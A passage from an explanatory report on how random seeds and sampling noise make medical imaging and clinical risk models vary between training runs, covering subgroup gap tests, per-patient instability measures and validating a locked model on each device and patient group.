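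Counting images as separate patients made the test for false-positive rates no better than chance. The race gap in false positives still held up under the stricter test. Its median in that hospital was 12 per 100 X-rays, about three times what chance would produce. The median AUC gap was 0.060, compared with 0.046 from chance alone.

Pooling hospitals also created a false impression of differences between races. With all patients combined, 40 of the 117 classifiers had a significant race gap in AUC, but none had one within either of the two hospitals that recorded race. The racial makeup of the patients differed between the two hospitals, so a difference between hospitals could look like a difference between races.

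The stricter test can also miss many real differences. When the researchers deliberately degraded the scores of the smallest group, the test detected the damage only 25% of the time at a median AUC gap of 0.042 and 64% of the time at a gap of 0.078.

### Permutation and jackknife tests

Both medical imaging experiments from 2020 included a test for noise. The skin experiment used a permutation test, which shuffled the skin-type labels among the cases. This test accounts for group size but assumes that borderline cases are equally common in every skin type. Suppose the models' predictions change with the seed on 25% of all cases but on 40% of type IV cases. The standard deviation for type IV would then be about a quarter larger than in the shuffled groups, even if the models were equally good and their errors were independent. The p-value of 0.03 for type IV could have arisen this way.

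A different shuffle avoids the problem by leaving every case in its group and, for each case separately, randomly reassigning the models' answers among the models. This preserves the number of models that got each case wrong but removes any tendency of one model to fail on many cases together. If the real models' scores vary more than the shuffled ones, errors are not independent. A test based on this principle gave p = 0.20 for the 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs and p = 0.002 on the unusual viewpoints of ObjectNet. These results agree with Jordan's estimates for ordinary and shifted images.

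The retinal experiment used the jackknife, which recalculates the standard deviation between models as cases are left out. If the result changes a lot, the standard deviation depends on a few patients and has a large standard error. This standard error measures only how unstable the standard deviation is, and doesn't remove the upward bias described by Jordan's proof, which is larger in the smaller test set.

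Suppose ten models are equally good on both sets of retinal images and make independent errors. Their scores would still vary about 3.6 times as much on 287 images as on 3,712, because of the difference in test set size alone. Comparing the two standard deviations with jackknife standard errors would then typically give a z-score of about 2. The reported 2.47 is therefore weaker evidence than its p-value of 0.007 suggests, unless the researchers also corrected the standard deviations for test set size, which they don't mention. The differing calibration curves are separate evidence, but they come from only two models.

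### Comparing two methods when the seed matters

Noise between seeds can also mislead a researcher who trains a new method and an old one once each, then claims that the new one is better. Sanchez and colleagues examined this problem in November 2025, starting from an earlier analysis of medical imaging papers. That analysis found that 86% of papers on classification, and 53% of those on outlining structures, had more than a 5% chance of naming the wrong method as better. It accounted for the size of the test set but not for the seed.

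Sanchez and colleagues added the seed to the standard error of the difference between methods A and B:

SE² = (s_A² + s_B² − 2 r s_A s_B)/n + δ_A² + δ_B².

Here s is the standard deviation of a method's score across patients, r is the correlation between the two methods' scores, and δ is the standard deviation between seeds. A larger test set shrinks the first term but does not change the δ terms. The table uses typical values of s and r for outlining tasks, with δ set to 0.01, and shows the lead in Dice score needed to keep the chance of picking the wrong method below 5%.

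| Test cases | Lead needed, ignoring the seed | Lead needed, allowing for the seed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.027 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 | 0.008 | 0.025 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.023 |

If δ really is 0.01, a lead of 0.01 is unreliable however large the test set is. But this estimate of δ comes from studies with small test sets, where the observed spread already includes sampling noise, so the formula may count some of that noise twice. If the true δ were as small as Jordan found for ordinary photographs, the seed would hardly matter. On a new camera, δ could be larger than 0.01.

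The δ terms belong in a claim about methods. A hospital choosing between two finished models for its own kind of patient can leave them out, because it won't retrain either model.

### Deciding whether a subgroup spread is real

The analysis needs a table with one row per patient and one column per seed. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), an audit of AI agents that explore simulated mazes, uses the same layout with maps in place of patients. It tested agents from 30 seeds on the same maps and split the variation in their scores into differences between seeds, differences between maps, seeds doing unusually well or badly on particular maps, and randomness when the same agent repeats a map. A medical model that always gives the same output for the same input has no variation of the last kind. The noise formula accounts for seeds doing unusually well or badly on particular patients, and what remains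 is the real difference between seeds.

A developer could then proceed as follows.

1. Before looking at any results, choose the patient groups, the score, the decision threshold and the smallest difference that would matter in the clinic.
2. Train at least ten models, varying both the starting weights and the data order, and check that they perform equally well on the held-out test.
3. Record whether each model was right about each patient. Calculate the variance between models within the group, and subtract the noise formula. With only ten models, multiply the formula's result by 10/9, because shares estimated from ten runs make it slightly too small.
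4. If patients have several images, average each patient's errors first and treat the patient as the case.
5. Shuffle the answers among models, patient by patient, and see how often the shuffled spread is as large as the real one.
6. Test the same models on new patients from the group. Models that really are better should stay ahead, and the spread should not shrink toward zero as patients are added.

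The formula in step 3 works for accuracy, sensitivity and other scores that average over patients. AUC is calculated from pairs of patients, so the developer would have to use step 6 or split the group in half and compare how the models rank in each half.

Suppose ten models have a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 798 patients, and the noise formula gives 0.9. Chance alone would usually produce a value between 0.5 and 1.3, so the spread is probably real, and the best estimate of its true size is √(1.5² − 0.9²) = 1.2 points. On 109 patients, the same models have a standard deviation of 2.6 points, and the formula gives 2.4. Chance alone would usually produce a value between 1.3 and 3.5, and the true spread could be anywhere from zero to 4 points. Researchers would need more patients to learn whether any one model's lead would last, since training more models would do little to show this.

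## Different risk scores for the same patient

When two training runs give the same patient different risk scores, such as 10% and 40%, the difference isn't due to sampling noise, and testing more patients won't shrink it.

### How the AUC hides individual changes

The table shows made-up scores from two models for four patients.

| Patient | Has the condition | Score from model A | Score from model B |
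|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 80% | 30% |
| 2 | Yes | 30% | 80% |
| 3 | No | 40% | 10% |
| 4 | No | 10% | 40% |

The AUC compares each patient who has the condition with each patient who doesn't, which makes four pairs here. Model A puts every pair in the right order except patients 2 and 3, and model B every pair except patients 1 and 4. Both AUCs are therefore 0.75, and the average squared errors are equal too. But at a decision threshold of 35%, model A flags patients 1 and 3 while model B flags patients 2 and 4, so the two models disagree on all four patients.

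Real models swap patients less neatly than this, but over thousands of patients, those who drop in the ranking tend to offset those who rise. A large test set then gives a very precise AUC that doesn't show which patients the model ranked correctly.

### Fifty scores for one chest X-ray

In *Individual predictions matter*, Zech, Forde and Littman (2019) retrained CheXNet 50 times. CheXNet is a network that detects 14 findings in chest X-rays. Only the order of the 78,468 training images changed between runs, as in the later study of sex gaps by Forde and colleagues.

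The AUC on 22,433 test images hardly changed across the 50 runs. For 12 of the 14 findings, the second-highest and second-lowest AUCs were less than 0.02 apart. To track individual images, the researchers converted each score to a percentile rank among all test images for that finding. The difference between an image's highest and lowest rank across the 50 runs averaged 43 points. One X-ray was at the 48th percentile for pneumonia in one run and at the 95th in another.

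This measure makes the spread look large for two reasons. It uses the most extreme of the 50 runs, so ten runs would give a smaller figure. Most X-rays also have low scores that lie close together, so a tiny change in predicted risk can move an image past thousands of others. The average predicted risk of pneumonia was only 1.2%, with a typical standard deviation between runs of 0.4 percentage points. The difference between runs would affect a radiology department that reads X-rays in order of their scores, but mostly not one that acts only on a predicted risk above 20%.

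Zech and colleagues also calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of an image's scores divided by their mean. It averaged 0.543, so the typical spread was more than half the size of the score. When they averaged the scores of ten models at a time, the coefficient fell to 0.169. If the runs vary independently, averaging ten models should divide the spread by √10, giving 0.172, which is close to the observed value. By the same rule, halving the remaining spread would require averaging 40 models.

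### Lists of patients to call

Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022), in *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning*, studied models that choose which patients should get help first. They used Stanford health records from about 1.6 million people to predict emergency hospital admissions within 30 days. In three other tasks, they predicted admissions for diabetes, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). For each task, they trained ten neural networks and ten logistic regressions, which are simpler models that convert a weighted sum of inputs into a probability.

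A care manager has time to call only a limited number of patients, K, so the researchers compared the K patients that each run ranked as highest-risk each month. They measured the overlap between two lists with the Jaccard index, the number of patients on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 100 patients with 80 names in common contain 120 different people, so their overlap is 80/120, or 0.67. The logistic regressions' lists overlapped more than the networks' for every task and list length. Short lists overlapped less than long ones, so the seed affects the selection most when staff can help the fewest patients.

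The researchers compared whole rankings with Kendall's rank correlation. It takes the number of patient pairs that two models put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. The table gives the average correlation over all pairs of runs.

| Admissions predicted | Logistic regression | Neural network |
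|---|---|---|
| Any emergency | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| COPD | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Diabetes | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Heart failure | 0.99 | 0.88 |

A correlation of 0.59 means that two runs rank about one in five pairs of patients in opposite orders. Many of those pairs are low-risk patients whom nobody would contact. When the researchers gave more weight to the top of the ranking, the correlation for diabetes rose to 0.83, still well below the 0.98 for logistic regression.

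Diabetes admissions were very rare, with 701 among five million predictions in the development data, which probably made the network less stable. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because COPD admissions were nearly as rare and the network was more stable than logistic regression at predicting them. The comparison also slightly favors logistic regression, because its weights always started at zero while the networks' starting weights were random.

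The diabetes network had a higher AUC than the logistic regression (0.89 against 0.83) but a much smaller area under the precision-recall curve (0.006 against 0.018). A developer who looked only at the AUC would have picked the network, which was worse on both stability and precision.

The seed also changed the share of women among the 30 patients at highest risk of any emergency admission, which varied by about 10 percentage points, or three patients, across the ten networks. Averaging ten networks at a time cut that variation to 5 points and raised the rank correlation from 0.93 to 0.98, above that of logistic regression, while the AUC stayed at 0.911. Because of the computation required, Lopez-Martinez and colleagues tried averaging only on the emergency task, so its effect on the much less stable diabetes rankings is unknown. They did not say how much instability a hospital should accept,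 arguing that this depends on how many patients staff can help and how often the model is retrained.

### When two networks give different diagnoses

Lockfisch and colleagues asked how often the fine-tuned networks in each of their groups of 50 gave a patient different diagnoses. Nearly all the networks had passed as equally accurate on a cautious test of overall accuracy. McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where exactly one of two models is right, distinguished many more of them, so the networks in some groups were only roughly equal in accuracy. In one group trained on abdominal CT scans, only 6 of the other 49 networks were indistinguishable from the best one on the test set. The best of 50 is partly lucky, which exaggerates its lead. About two thirds of the group were indistinguishable from the first network the team had trained.

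The share of cases on which the 50 networks did not all agree ranged from 1.2% in one blood-cell group to 50% in one breast-ultrasound group. A case counts even if only one network differs from the rest, so this share grows with the number of networks. The chance that two randomly chosen networks disagree is more useful to a hospital considering retraining its model. It was 0.4% in the blood-cell group and 10.6% in the breast-ultrasound group.

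For a single patient, the agreement between M models is

agreement = Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [M(M − 1)],

where n_c is the number of models that choose diagnosis c. It equals the probability that two different models, drawn at random, give the same diagnosis. If 40 of 50 networks call a lump malignant and 10 call it benign, the agreement is (40 × 39 + 10 × 9)/(50 × 49), or 0.67. Even an evenly split group would score 0.49, so Lockfisch and colleagues rescale the measure to run from 0 for the most even split possible to 1 for unanimity. The patient with the lump then scores 0.36.

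Using a larger network seems to reduce disagreement when it also improves accuracy, and to make little difference otherwise. The researchers tested the effect of size because larger networks can fit the same data in more ways, which could make them disagree more. They trained two sizes of one design, with 5.3 million and 19.5 million weights. On retinal scans and breast ultrasounds, the larger version was 4.4 points more accurate, and the share of unanimous cases rose by 9.9 and 12.8 points. On the other three kinds of image, neither accuracy nor unanimity changed by more than 0.7 points.

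Switching to a larger network can make a model more consistent overall but still make some patients' diagnoses less certain. The reported percentages imply that, of the 156 breast ultrasounds in the test set, 34 became unanimous with the larger network and 14 stopped being unanimous.

### Abstaining when models disagree

Lockfisch and colleagues also tested using the disagreement between networks to decide which cases to leave to a doctor. They combined two, five or ten networks and accepted an answer only when all of them agreed. The accepted answers were correct more often than a single network's.

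Requiring every network in a group to agree leaves some patients without an answer, and larger groups leave more. If 49 of the 50 networks agree on a case, a random group of ten will include the other network 20% of the time and abstain. For the lump that divided the networks 40 to 10, five networks would be unanimous about 31% of the time and ten networks about 8%. A hospital can therefore control how much work goes back to its doctors by choosing the group size.

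The researchers then compared pairs of unanimous groups. On one set of abdominal CT networks, the rate at which a second predictor gave the same answer rose from 93.3% for single networks to 95.9% for groups of ten. On two sets of breast-ultrasound networks it fell, in one case from 89.4% to 87.0%. The second group left almost all of the remaining 13% of cases to a doctor. Two groups will almost never give firm but opposite answers, because even when the 50 networks split evenly, ten drawn at random are unanimous less than once in a thousand draws. Abstention nearly removes contradictory diagnoses, but the seed still affects which patients get an automatic diagnosis.

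### Interval width and flip rate

*Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Miller and Blume, 2026) proposed two measures for models that output a risk. The interval width is the size of the range that contains the middle 95% of a patient's scores across repeated training runs. The flip rate is the share of pairs of runs that put the patient on opposite sides of the decision threshold.

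A patient might get these risk scores from ten runs: 12%, 14%, 15%, 17%, 18%, 19%, 19%, 22%, 24% and 27%. With a threshold of 20%, three runs flag her and seven don't. Ten runs make 45 pairs, and 7 × 3 = 21 of those pairs disagree, so her flip rate is 21/45, or 47%. The flip rate is highest when half the runs flag a patient. With many runs, that maximum is about 50%, so a rate of 40% is close to the worst possible.

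Miller and Blume first used simulated patients, whose true risks they knew. They trained each type of model 100 times on the same patients with a different seed each time, and another 100 times on newly drawn patients. The table gives results for patients with a true risk between 50% and 60%, which includes the decision threshold of about 53%. Widths are in percentage points.

| Model | Training patients | Width, new seeds | Width, new patients | Flip rate, new seeds | Flip rate, new patients |
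|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, deterministic solver | 500 | 0 | 25.9 | 0% | 31.3% |
| Logistic regression, deterministic solver | 5,000 | 0 | 8.1 | 0% | 11.6% |
| Logistic regression, random batches | 500 | 8.4 | 23.8 | 6.2% | 28.5% |
| Logistic regression, random batches | 5,000 | 10.7 | 11.6 | 13.4% | 14.2% |
| Two-layer neural network | 500 | 13.6 | 49.0 | 8.3% | 40.4% |
| Two-layer neural network | 5,000 | 9.5 | 15.4 | 11.1% | 17.3% |

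All these models were right about 73% or 74% of the time, so accuracy did not reveal the differences. Miller and Blume found that with 500 training patients, new seeds produced a range of risk scores little more than a quarter as wide as new patients did. With 5,000, the range was about three fifths as wide. These results only partly support their description of the seed's effect on neural networks as comparable to that of new patients.

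The logistic regression rows show that even a model with only six weights can depend on its seed. Training on small random batches of patients produces slightly different weights on each run. With 5,000 patients, that alone caused nearly as many flips as drawing new patients. A developer could remove the seed's effect from this model by switching to a deterministic solver, which finds the same weights every time.

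The researchers then used real data from GUSTO-I, a trial of clot-dissolving drugs in heart-attack patients, 7% of whom died within 30 days. Neural networks again gave individual patients a wider range of scores than logistic regression did. But the patients with the widest ranges were at high risk, far above the 7% threshold, so much of the variation didn't change any decisions. A patient gets the same treatment whether her predicted risk of death is 30% or 50%, although her doctor might describe her chances quite differently. The networks had about 34,000 weights and were trained on at most 5,000 patients, so a developer with more data might see less variation.

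### The seed compared with the sample of patients

Statisticians had already used the GUSTO-I data to study how a model's predictions change when it is trained on different patients. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, fitted a logistic regression, then refitted it hundreds of times on randomly redrawn training patients. With 500 training patients, someone whose original predicted risk was 20% got predictions ranging from about 0% to 80%, yet 95% of the refitted models had an AUC between 0.77 and 0.82. With all 40,830 patients, the same person's predictions ranged only from 15% to 25%.

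Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, measure changes in decisions with a classification instability index, the share of refitted models that put a patient on the other side of the threshold from the original model. Unlike the flip rate, the index treats one model as the reference, as does the measure that *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* calls discrepancy. In the 500-patient example, with a threshold of 10%, some patients with an original risk of 20% had an index of 15% to 20%, so a model developed on another sample of patients could have put them below the threshold.

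Similar results across seeds are therefore weak evidence that a model is reliable when the training set is small. Logistic regression with a deterministic solver gives the same predictions with every seed, but those predictions were still unreliable when it was trained on 500 patients. More data reduces the variation caused by the choice of patients, but it may have less effect on the variation caused by the seed. The chest X-ray networks were trained on 78,468 images, and their scores still varied a great deal between seeds. None of these studies measured both effects on medical images, so it is not known which is larger there.

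Riley and Collins recommend refitting a model on at least 200 resampled sets of patients, which is easy for a regression but takes far more computation for a large network. Lockfisch and colleagues think it is more practical to train networks with different seeds on the full data, particularly for rare conditions, where resampling can leave out cases needed for training.

Developers' choices can matter as much as chance. Riley and Collins trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on 752 of the heart-attack patients. With the software's default settings, a patient's predicted risk differed by an average of 4.7 percentage points between the original and refitted models. Limiting the trees to three levels cut the average difference to 1.9 points.

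The choice of method can have an even larger effect. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) predicted blood clots in the leg for 6,087 patients using a logistic regression and a neural network, which both had an AUC of 0.84. At a 2% threshold, the regression detected 98% of clots and correctly cleared 31% of the other patients, while the network detected 82% and cleared 75%. The researchers built only one model with each method, so part of this gap could come from the network's seed.

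### How much the disagreement matters

Doctors disagree too. Zech and colleagues cite a study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which radiologists reading abdominal and pelvic CT scans disagreed with a colleague 30% of the time and with their own earlier reading 25% of the time. Two of Lockfisch's networks gave different diagnoses in at most 11% of cases. The comparison is loose, because a radiologist interprets a whole scan while a network picks from a few labels, but the radiologists' disagreements show that medicine isn't perfectly consistent now.

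The argument is less convincing as a defense of relying on one network. A radiologist who is unsure can say so in the report or ask a colleague. A network's score of 40% doesn't show that another training run would have produced 10%, and running the same model on the same image again won't reveal this either.

Another reply is that most flips affect patients whose decision is close anyway. A well-chosen threshold is set where the benefits and harms of acting balance, so a patient whose true risk is near it loses little either way. Miller and Blume's simulation supports this for changes of seed. With 500 training patients, the network's flip rate was 8.3% in the band around the threshold, 0.7% for true risks between 70% and 80%, and zero above 80%. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of models that predict reoffending, likewise concludes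 that disagreement may be far milder than worst-case analysis suggests, and that it matters where the disagreement falls relative to the threshold.

Nobody knows a real patient's true risk. A score near the threshold may belong to someone whose risk is close to it, or to someone who would score far from it in another run. The kidney model's flipped alerts could have come from either kind of patient. Training the model several times helps tell them apart. Scores of 19% and 21% for the same patient are much less worrying than scores of 5% and 60%.

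Averaging over models can itself reverse a close decision. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his cancer risk were at least 5%. The fitted model put his risk at 5.1%, but the average over models refitted to resampled patient data was 4.7%, below his threshold. The researchers want models to show this kind of uncertainty, and patient groups they consulted generally wanted to hear about it. But the researchers do not recommend that doctors present it to every patient, since some would find it confusing or would rather not know.

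How much instability is tolerable also depends on what the model is for. Riley and Collins point out that a model can improve a population's health even if its predictions for individuals are unstable. A rule that offers statins to everyone above a set predicted risk may prevent many heart attacks, even if another version of the model would have picked somewhat different people. The argument is weaker when a doctor uses the score to advise one patient about surgery.

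Agreement between models can also be misleading. In Lockfisch's study, the networks were often wrong on cases where they disagreed, which makes disagreement a useful warning. But the networks trained on chest X-rays made many of the same errors. In one group, even the most accurate network got 16.4% of findings wrong, while two networks typically disagreed on only 2.7%. Each finding is either present or absent, so when two networks disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. More than nine in ten of a typical network's errors were therefore shared by the other. Some of these may be mistakes in the reference labels, but a group of ten networks would have reported nearly all of them unanimously. Training more copies with new seeds can't expose such errors. A developer has to compare the answers with diagnoses from another source, such as a biopsy or a later scan.

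## What testing one trained model can establish

A hospital that buys a prediction model gets one of the many sets of weights that the training pipeline could have produced. Developers usually freeze those weights before release. The resulting locked model always gives the same output for the same input, but locking doesn't show how the model will behave on an untested camera, because a new camera supplies new inputs.

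### Four inferences from a test result

A good test result can tempt people into four different conclusions.

| Evidence | Conclusion | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| A locked model did well on one camera | The same model will keep doing well on that camera | Yes, given enough cases and no drift |
| A model did well on the held-out test | It will do well on a new camera or in one patient group | Not without a test there |
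| One trained model did well | Another model from the same pipeline will do well | Not for properties that vary with the seed |
| A model passed one stress test | It will pass a different one | Rarely, unless the two tests are nearly the same |

Predicting how a locked model will perform under conditions already tested is an ordinary sampling problem. If the model detects 90% of retinopathy cases in a large random sample of a clinic's patients, it should detect about 90% among the clinic's next patients, whichever seed produced it. Even a kidney model that relies on the hour of the blood draw will perform about as well as it did in testing while the hospital's blood-draw schedule stays the same.

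The "no drift" condition is hard to meet, though. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how EuroSCORE, a formula that predicts death after heart surgery, performed in British and Irish data from 2001 to 2011. Its AUC did not steadily decline. But at the start the formula predicted an average mortality of 5.6% when 4.1% of patients died, and by the end it predicted 7.6% when 2.8% died. The patients and the surgery had changed over that period, while the formula stayed the same.

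Seed dependence undermines the other three conclusions. The ten retinal models had similar held-out scores, but their performance seemed to vary more on the fifth camera, so a held-out score isn't enough to predict performance there. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* reports a genetics experiment in which the link between held-out scores and performance on a new group was weak. The researchers built 1,000 linear formulas for predicting eye pressure, each using a different selection from groups of nearly interchangeable genetic variants. The formulas' scores were about equal on British participants but varied far more on non-British ones, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135.

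The same paper concludes from its language experiments that stress-test results are "statements about individual model checkpoints, and not about architectures or learning algorithms". (A checkpoint is a saved set of weights.) The experiments also measured how scores on different stress tests correlated across 100 copies of a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Scores on two tests with misspelled words had a correlation of 0.8, but most pairs of different tests had a correlation of 0.2 or less.

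This matters less when the spread between seeds is small, and it can be tiny. *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (2026) converted heart-transplant models into nomograms, charts from which a doctor can read off a risk. Repeating the conversion with three seeds changed the results by only a tenth to a hundredth of the width of their confidence intervals, and the verdict for all 20 nomograms stayed the same. Calibration was somewhat more sensitive to the seed than the AUC was. The original models stayed fixed, so the experiment shows only that one run of the conversion was a fair guide to the others.

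### Averages that hide failures

A model's held-out score gives some indication of how well it will do at a new hospital. When researchers compare many models of different designs, those that score higher at the original hospital usually also score higher at a new one, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, found that this pattern can hold across a whole test set even when it fails for some groups of cases within it.

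Researchers trained 1,800 models on four public collections of chest X-rays to recognize whether an image showed any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth collection. Across the models, accuracy on the original four collections and accuracy on the fifth had a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then used a search algorithm to look for images in the fifth collection on which the models that were more accurate on the original four did worse. It found 55,000, about 77% of the total, on which the correlation was −0.60. In the tissue-slide task, a similar search found 60,000 such patches among the fifth hospital's 146,722.

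The team ran the search with one set of models and measured the correlation with another, so the result isn't specific to the models used in the search. The correlation stayed strongly positive on randomly selected images. It was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, which suggests that the search had found something other than hard cases. In the chest X-rays, 68% of the images the search selected came from patients with certain diseases of the lining of the lungs, compared with 61% of all images.

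MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes a researcher who says that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data. "Worst" ranks the model against the others compared, so the figure doesn't mean that the model fails for up to three quarters of patients.

| Patients at the second hospital | Model A correct | Model B correct |
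|---|---|---|
| 770 in the selected group | 610 | 620 |
| 230 others | 210 | 170 |
| All 1,000 | 820 | 790 |

Model A is better than the other model across all 1,000 patients but slightly worse overall on a group of 770 of them (77%). The two models could still agree on most of those 770. Images that every model gets right don't affect which model does better, so a search can add many of them to a group without changing the sign of the correlation. The size of the group is therefore a poor guide to how many patients would get a worse answer from the better model.

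Salaudeen and colleagues' preprint described accuracy on the line as "often" an artifact of averaging, but their conference abstract uses the safer wording "can be." The models differed by design and settings as well as by chance, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the seed. It still gives a hospital a good reason to ask for results by patient group, even when the overall score at its own site is high.

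### Testing the exact model on each device

The sound inference suggests validating the exact model that the hospital will use, with the same weights, image processing and decision threshold, under each condition in which the hospital will use it.

*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) shows why one pooled result isn't enough. The researchers ran a commercial cancer-detection model on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening program that used three kinds of machine. The model gives each mammogram a score from 0 to 100, and they first applied the same threshold to scores from all three machines.

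| Machine | Cancers | Mammograms flagged | Sensitivity, shared threshold | Sensitivity, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 74 | 23.5% | 90.5% | 87.8% |
| GE | 21 | 22.7% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Philips | 35 | 5.0% | 65.7% | 77.1% |

Overall sensitivity was 83.8%, but no single machine's sensitivity was close to that figure. Scores for images from the Philips machine were about 10 points lower, even after adjustment for age, breast density and other differences between the women. According to the manufacturer, most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Lowering the Philips threshold recovered four of the 12 missed cancers. Because there were only 35 Philips cancers, the true Philips sensitivity at the shared threshold could be anywhere from 48% to 81%, though even 81% would be poor.

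Grouping machines by make may be too coarse. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography model on 115,973 women in the UK. The model recalled 6.3% of women screened with an older Hologic machine and 10.9% of those screened with a newer Hologic machine.

The validation plan should also cover more than the AUC, because the AUC can stay high even when a model's threshold is unusable. Kelly and colleagues later ran the same model at 12 London sites without letting it affect care. The AUC was 0.98, as before, but at the threshold chosen from 2016 data the model recalled 11.3% of women in one screening service and 12.3% in the other. Both rates were above target, which made the threshold unusable for the services, and the team had to reset it after about two weeks.

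A test plan for a retinal model might require the following on every camera and in every main patient group. The minimum values are made up, because the right ones depend on how harmful a missed case is and how many referrals the clinic can handle.

| Measure | Floor |
|---|---|
| AUC | At least 0.90 |
| Sensitivity at the clinic's threshold | At least 85% |
| Healthy eyes correctly cleared at that threshold | At least 80% |
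| Observed cases divided by predicted cases | Between 0.8 and 1.25 |

Developers should write the floors down before seeing any results, because it is easy to justify accepting 82% afterward. Sourav and colleagues set their criterion in advance when they compared ways of combining their retinal networks. A new method counted as an improvement on their own test images only if its average gain exceeded the usual variation between seeds and it showed a gain with each of the three seeds. They reported that neither of their two new methods met this criterion.

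The plan also needs a rule for groups that are too small to judge. Kelly and colleagues required the model to match a human reader to within 5 percentage points. Among women of mixed ethnicity, its sensitivity was 4.8 points lower, but the interval ran from 16 points lower to no difference. Because the interval extended past the 5-point margin, the model didn't meet the requirement for this group. The data don't show whether the model is worse for these women or whether there were too few cancers among them. A developer could collect more cases or restrict the model's use, but shouldn't treat the model as having passed for this group.

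### How many patients a test needs

Only patients with the disease contribute to an estimate of sensitivity. *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* gives the standard formula for the total number of patients:

n = z² × S(1 − S) / (L² × P),

where S is the expected sensitivity, L is the margin of error on either side, P is the prevalence of the disease, and z is 1.96 for a 95% confidence interval. Leaving out P gives the number of patients with the disease. To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points, a researcher needs

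1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² = 138.3,

or 139 patients with the disease. If 10% of a clinic's patients have it, the clinic must test about 1,390 people to find them.

The requirement applies to each condition separately, so testing five cameras would require nearly 7,000 people. Rare diseases require many more. In the Swiss study, 5,764 mammograms from the Philips machine included 35 cancers. At that rate, finding 139 cancers would take about 23,000 mammograms. At 10% prevalence, the 287 photographs from the unseen retinal camera would include about 29 diseased eyes, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 90% only to within 11 percentage points.

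Researchers sometimes misapply this formula. *Diagnostic accuracy of limited gastric biopsy strategies for detecting premalignant gastric lesions* reports that its protocol had applied the calculation to all patients instead of those with lesions. The study included 74 patients with lesions instead of the 196 it needed, and its margin of error was about 8 percentage points instead of 5. Using an average prevalence can also mislead. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* used an average of 10% for a test that detects many infections, and acknowledges that this didn't ensure enough cases of each one. The researchers planned to add stored and artificial samples for the rare infections. Adding stored images of diseased patients would likewise reduce the number of new patients needed to test sensitivity, but the images must come from the right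 device, and calibration still has to be checked in a group where the disease has its natural prevalence.

Showing that a model's sensitivity exceeds a required minimum takes more patients than estimating that sensitivity. Suppose the minimum is 85% and the true sensitivity is 90%. With 139 diseased patients, the lower end of the confidence interval will be above 85% only about half the time. To have an 80% chance of showing that the model meets the minimum, a developer needs about 360 diseased patients, which means testing about 3,600 people at 10% prevalence. For calibration, Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 patients in the rarer outcome group.

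### What retraining adds

Training the pipeline again with other seeds shows which properties stay the same across models and which vary with the seed, but it doesn't improve the estimate for the model on sale. If ten models all have a sensitivity between 88% and 91% on images from a phone camera, the developer has some reason to expect the same of the next version. If they range from 70% to 91%, and the spread exceeds what sampling noise would produce, the training data don't determine this property, and any later version could land at the bottom of the range. If all ten score about 70%, a new seed won't help, and the developer needs different data or a different design.

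Training ten models instead of one mostly adds computing time, because all ten can use the same test patients and diagnoses. The added time is trivial for small models but substantial for a large network, since ten runs take ten times as much computing as one. Developers who fine-tune a foundation model can save computing time by repeating only the fine-tuning, but they miss any effect of the seed used in pre-training. D'Amour and colleagues pre-trained one language model five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. On one task, copies with the same pre-training tended to resemble each other in how strongly they associated occupations with gender. A hospital that fine-tunes someone else's foundation model can't vary the pre-training seed.

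### Choosing the best seed

If a developer has ten models that really differ, releasing the one that did best on the hardest stress test can help, as it did with the tissue-slide layers chosen using a small sample from the new hospital. But luck inflates the chosen model's score on that test, just as it makes the gap between groups look smaller when developers keep the model with the smallest gap.

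Suppose ten models all have a true sensitivity of 90% on a new camera, and the developer tests them on 139 diseased patients. Each estimate has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. If the models' errors were independent, the best of the ten would appear to have a sensitivity of about 94%. Models that differ only in their random seed share many errors, so the overestimate would be smaller, but it could still make a model appear to meet a minimum sensitivity that it doesn't meet.

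The simplest remedy is a new test set from the same camera, with patients whose data were not used to choose the model. When patients are scarce, a statistical correction can help. *Statistical Inference for Diagnostic Test Accuracy Studies with Multiple Comparisons* (2021) assesses five cancer models at five thresholds each on 190 patients and adjusts for comparing all 25 combinations. *A multiple testing framework for diagnostic accuracy studies with co-primary endpoints* (2019) uses an estimate for the chosen model that, in large samples, is too high at most half the time.

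Choosing a threshold is the same kind of selection. Blum and colleagues used the same mammograms to pick the best threshold for each machine and to measure sensitivity at that threshold, so even the 77.1% for the Philips machine is probably a little too high.

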